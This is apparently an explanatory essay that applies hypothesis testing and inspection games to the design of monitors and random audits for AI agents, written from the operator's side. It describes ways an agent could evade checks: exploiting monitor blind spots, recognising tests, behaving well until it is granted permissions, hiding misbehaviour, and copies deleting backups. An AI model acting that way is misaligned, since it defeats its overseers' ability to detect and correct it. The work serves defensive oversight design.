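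Suppose an honest agent is suspected of both theft and sabotage. A network check takes 1 unit of effort and gives 2 bits of evidence against theft but none against sabotage. A code review takes 4 units and gives 2 bits against sabotage but none against theft. A general review takes 2 units and gives half a bit against each. Reaching 10 bits against both suspicions takes 25 units with five of each specialised check, compared with 40 units for 20 general reviews. Scoring each check alone by its weaker result would wrongly favour the general review, because both specialised checks would score zero.

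Vershinin and colleagues also analysed checks whose resource use becomes clear only while they are running, such as a query that may time out. They derived a condition for when abandoning a slow check and starting another uses fewer resources.

### A cheap monitor and an expensive reviewer

Suppose the example monitor uses 1 unit of the checking budget per action. A human reviewer uses 100 units per action, catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of proper ones. If the agent misbehaves at every step, the reviewer supplies 8.5 bits per action and the monitor 3.0, so the reviewer is worth at most 2.8 times as many units as the monitor. If only 1% of the agent's actions are bad, that limit rises to 9.4 times, because a low false-alarm rate matters more when misbehaviour is rare. Since the reviewer uses 100 times as many units, having a human check every action is a poor use of the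 budget in both cases.

A better plan is to send the reviewer only the actions the monitor flags. The table compares the policies for an agent that misbehaves in 1% of its actions, using the same first estimate of cost as above.

| Policy | Evidence per action | Cost per action | Cost of 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 0.0022 bits | 1 | 4,650 |
| Reviewer checks every action | 0.020 bits | 100 | 49,400 |
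| Reviewer checks alarms, independent errors | 0.041 bits | 2.6 | 630 |
| Reviewer checks alarms, shared false alarms | 0.0094 bits | 2.6 | 2,760 |

If their errors are independent, having the reviewer check only the actions the monitor flags gives twice as much evidence per action as having the reviewer check everything. The combination catches fewer bad actions (54%), but a false alarm now requires both the monitor and the reviewer to wrongly flag a proper action, which happens once in 100,000 actions. The last row assumes that the monitor also flags every proper action the reviewer would wrongly flag. This removes much of the advantage, but the combination still costs less than the monitor alone.

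*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) studies a similar arrangement, in which an AI scores items and a human examines some of them more closely. The investigator decides in advance how many items to pay for, then, as results come in, chooses which checks to run and when to stop.

The table also assumes that the monitor catches 60% of bad actions, whichever ones the agent chooses. An agent that knew which bad actions the monitor misses could take only those, and the reviewer would never see them. The operator can guard against this by also sending the reviewer a random 1% of unflagged actions, which adds about 1 unit to the cost per action. The reviewer would then have a 36% chance of catching at least one of 50 bad actions that the monitor misses.

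### When the agent knows the policy

*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) points out that the rate of evidence in Chernoff's theory is the value of a zero-sum game in which the investigator picks a mix of checks and an imaginary opponent picks the alternative that is hardest to rule out. Inspection games have a real opponent. According to Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, the subject grew out of arms control in the 1960s and extends hypothesis testing to a party that chooses its conduct strategically.

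An early example is Melvin Dresher's game, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses and extends. An inspector distributes m inspections over n periods. The inspected party may break the rules in one period and can see when inspections happen. An inspection catches a violation only if both fall in the same period.

If the only penalty is that the violation fails, an inspector who can check m of n periods should make every set of m periods equally likely. A lone violation is then caught with probability m/n. No other schedule can guarantee more, because the inspection probabilities for the n periods add up to m. At least one period therefore has a probability of m/n or less, and a violator who knows the policy can choose that period. If the schedule is predictable, the violator can choose a period that won't be inspected, so the guaranteed probability is zero. With 20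 inspections over 1,000 periods, the equal-likelihood policy catches a lone violation with probability 2%, the same as for a random audit.

Watching the inspector doesn't help the violator in this game. A violator who acts in the first period is caught with probability m/n. If he instead waits until the inspections are over, he cannot act when the last inspection falls in the last period, which also happens with probability m/n.

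Von Stengel extends the game to several violations of different value. If the penalty is proportional to what each violation would have gained, the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the other party plans or has already got away with. This is useful because an inspector usually can't tell what happened in uninspected periods.

#### Announcing the policy

An inspector can also gain by announcing the inspection probabilities and committing to them. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection. If a violation succeeds, the violator gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If it is caught, the violator loses 1 and the inspector loses 0.5. The inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second.

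Without a commitment, the violator breaks the rules in the first period with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is 0.67. If the violator never broke the rules in the first period, the inspector would be tempted to save the inspection for the second, which would make first-period violations safe. Committing to the same inspection probabilities removes that temptation. The violator then gains nothing by breaking the rules in the first period, and does so in the second only if the inspection has already been used. The inspector's expected loss falls to 0.33.

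In the general version of this game, the inspected party obeys the rules while any inspections remain and breaks them once they run out. An operator should therefore avoid a fixed quota of checks that an agent can count. The operator can instead draw each check independently with a fixed probability, so that the agent learns nothing about later checks from earlier ones. Von Stengel suggests a similar arrangement for treaties, with an agreed overall frequency and a public randomising device.

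### When does checking deter misbehaviour?

Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, note that an inspector can use technical facts such as detection probabilities to work out the best way to detect a violation quickly, but that deterrence also depends on what the inspected party wants.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple condition. If an undetected violation gains the violator d and a detected one costs b, then obeying the rules is the better choice when

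miss rate < b / (b + d)

An audit that misses a lone bad act 98% of the time deters it only if the penalty for being caught is more than 49 times the gain from the act. If the audit misses a series of 50 bad acts 36% of the time, a penalty of 0.57 times the total gain is enough. False alarms weaken deterrence because they also punish agents that follow the rules.

Avenhaus applies similar reasoning to ticket inspections in Munich. If the fine is 50 times the fare, checking 2% of passengers makes dodging the fare no cheaper, on average, than paying it. The real fines and inspection rates roughly fitted the theory, yet the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half the inspectors' cost. Avenhaus says this was partly because regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked. An AI agent that can tell a test from real use has the same advantage.

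These works model people, companies and states, and none tests whether the threat of detection changes an AI agent's behaviour. Being caught might lead to an agent's shutdown or retraining, but the agent may not care about either, in which case b is zero and no detection rate deters it. An agent that does care has a reason to behave well, but also to conceal any misbehaviour more carefully. If misbehaviour is a habit learned in training and the agent doesn't weigh risks, the formula doesn't apply.

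Random checks are still worthwhile in all these cases. As long as the agent can't predict or recognise the checks, their chance of catching a bad action doesn't depend on its motives. When a check does catch one, the operator can correct or withdraw the agent.

### Rewarding evidence of good conduct

Two papers from 2026 study rewards for passing tests, with drug approval as their main example. In Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez's *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, a company decides how large each trial should be and when to give up. The regulator multiplies the evidence from successive trials and approves the drug if the product reaches a threshold. The chance of approving an ineffective drug stays below a fixed limit however the company plans its trials. The scheme also subsidises part of the cost of trials for approved drugs. In simulations based on antibiotic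 development, it raised the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with standard one-off trials.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) studies which rewards would make it unprofitable for a company to test an ineffective drug, even if the company can stop whenever the results look good. If the regulator pays the reward at the end, these are exactly the rewards that form an e-process when divided by the cost of entry.

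The regulator can also pay at milestones. Suppose entry costs $1 million, and the company earns $3 million when the evidence first reaches 10 to 1, another $30 million at 100 to 1 and another $300 million at 1,000 to 1. By Ville's inequality, an ineffective drug reaches these levels with probabilities of at most 10%, 1% and 0.1%. A company with an ineffective drug would therefore earn at most $0.3 million on average from each milestone, or $0.9 million in total, which is less than the cost of entry.

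An operator could similarly give an AI agent wider permissions as evidence of its good conduct builds up. But unlike a drug company, which can't make an ineffective drug work during a trial, an agent can behave well until it has earned the permissions it wants, so the operator would have to keep checking after granting them. The method works better when the agent can't fake the result. Chugg and colleagues cite work by Velasevic and colleagues that uses related tests to design contracts that protect customers if an AI provider secretly downgrades its model.

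### Can evidence be pooled across copies?

Copies of an AI model share the same weights, so misbehaviour by one copy is evidence about the others, and a monitor can pool the evidence from all of them. Suppose 1,000 copies each work through one session, and a misbehaving copy provides 0.01 bits of evidence. One session is then far too little to go on, but if all the copies misbehave, together they provide 10 bits. A single pooled test also avoids the extra 10 bits that a monitor would need to keep the overall false-alarm rate as low across 1,000 separate tests.

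Pooling works much less well if the copies behave differently. This may happen because they have different instructions and tasks, or because text planted by an outsider affects only one of them. If one copy in ten misbehaves, the average evidence per session falls about a hundredfold, as it does when an agent misbehaves in only some of its actions. The 1,000 sessions then supply about 0.1 bits in total. Copies can also share harmless habits that trigger false alarms. If the baseline doesn't account for such a habit, pooling more copies will make the operator more confident in a false accusation.

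Pooling can help catch severe acts that each copy commits only once, but only after they have done damage. If 50 copies each delete a backup and a perfect auditor examines 2% of actions, the auditor has a 64% chance of catching at least one deletion. If copies kept deleting backups one after another, an average of 49 deletions would go unnoticed before the first catch. The operator could then withdraw every copy of the model.
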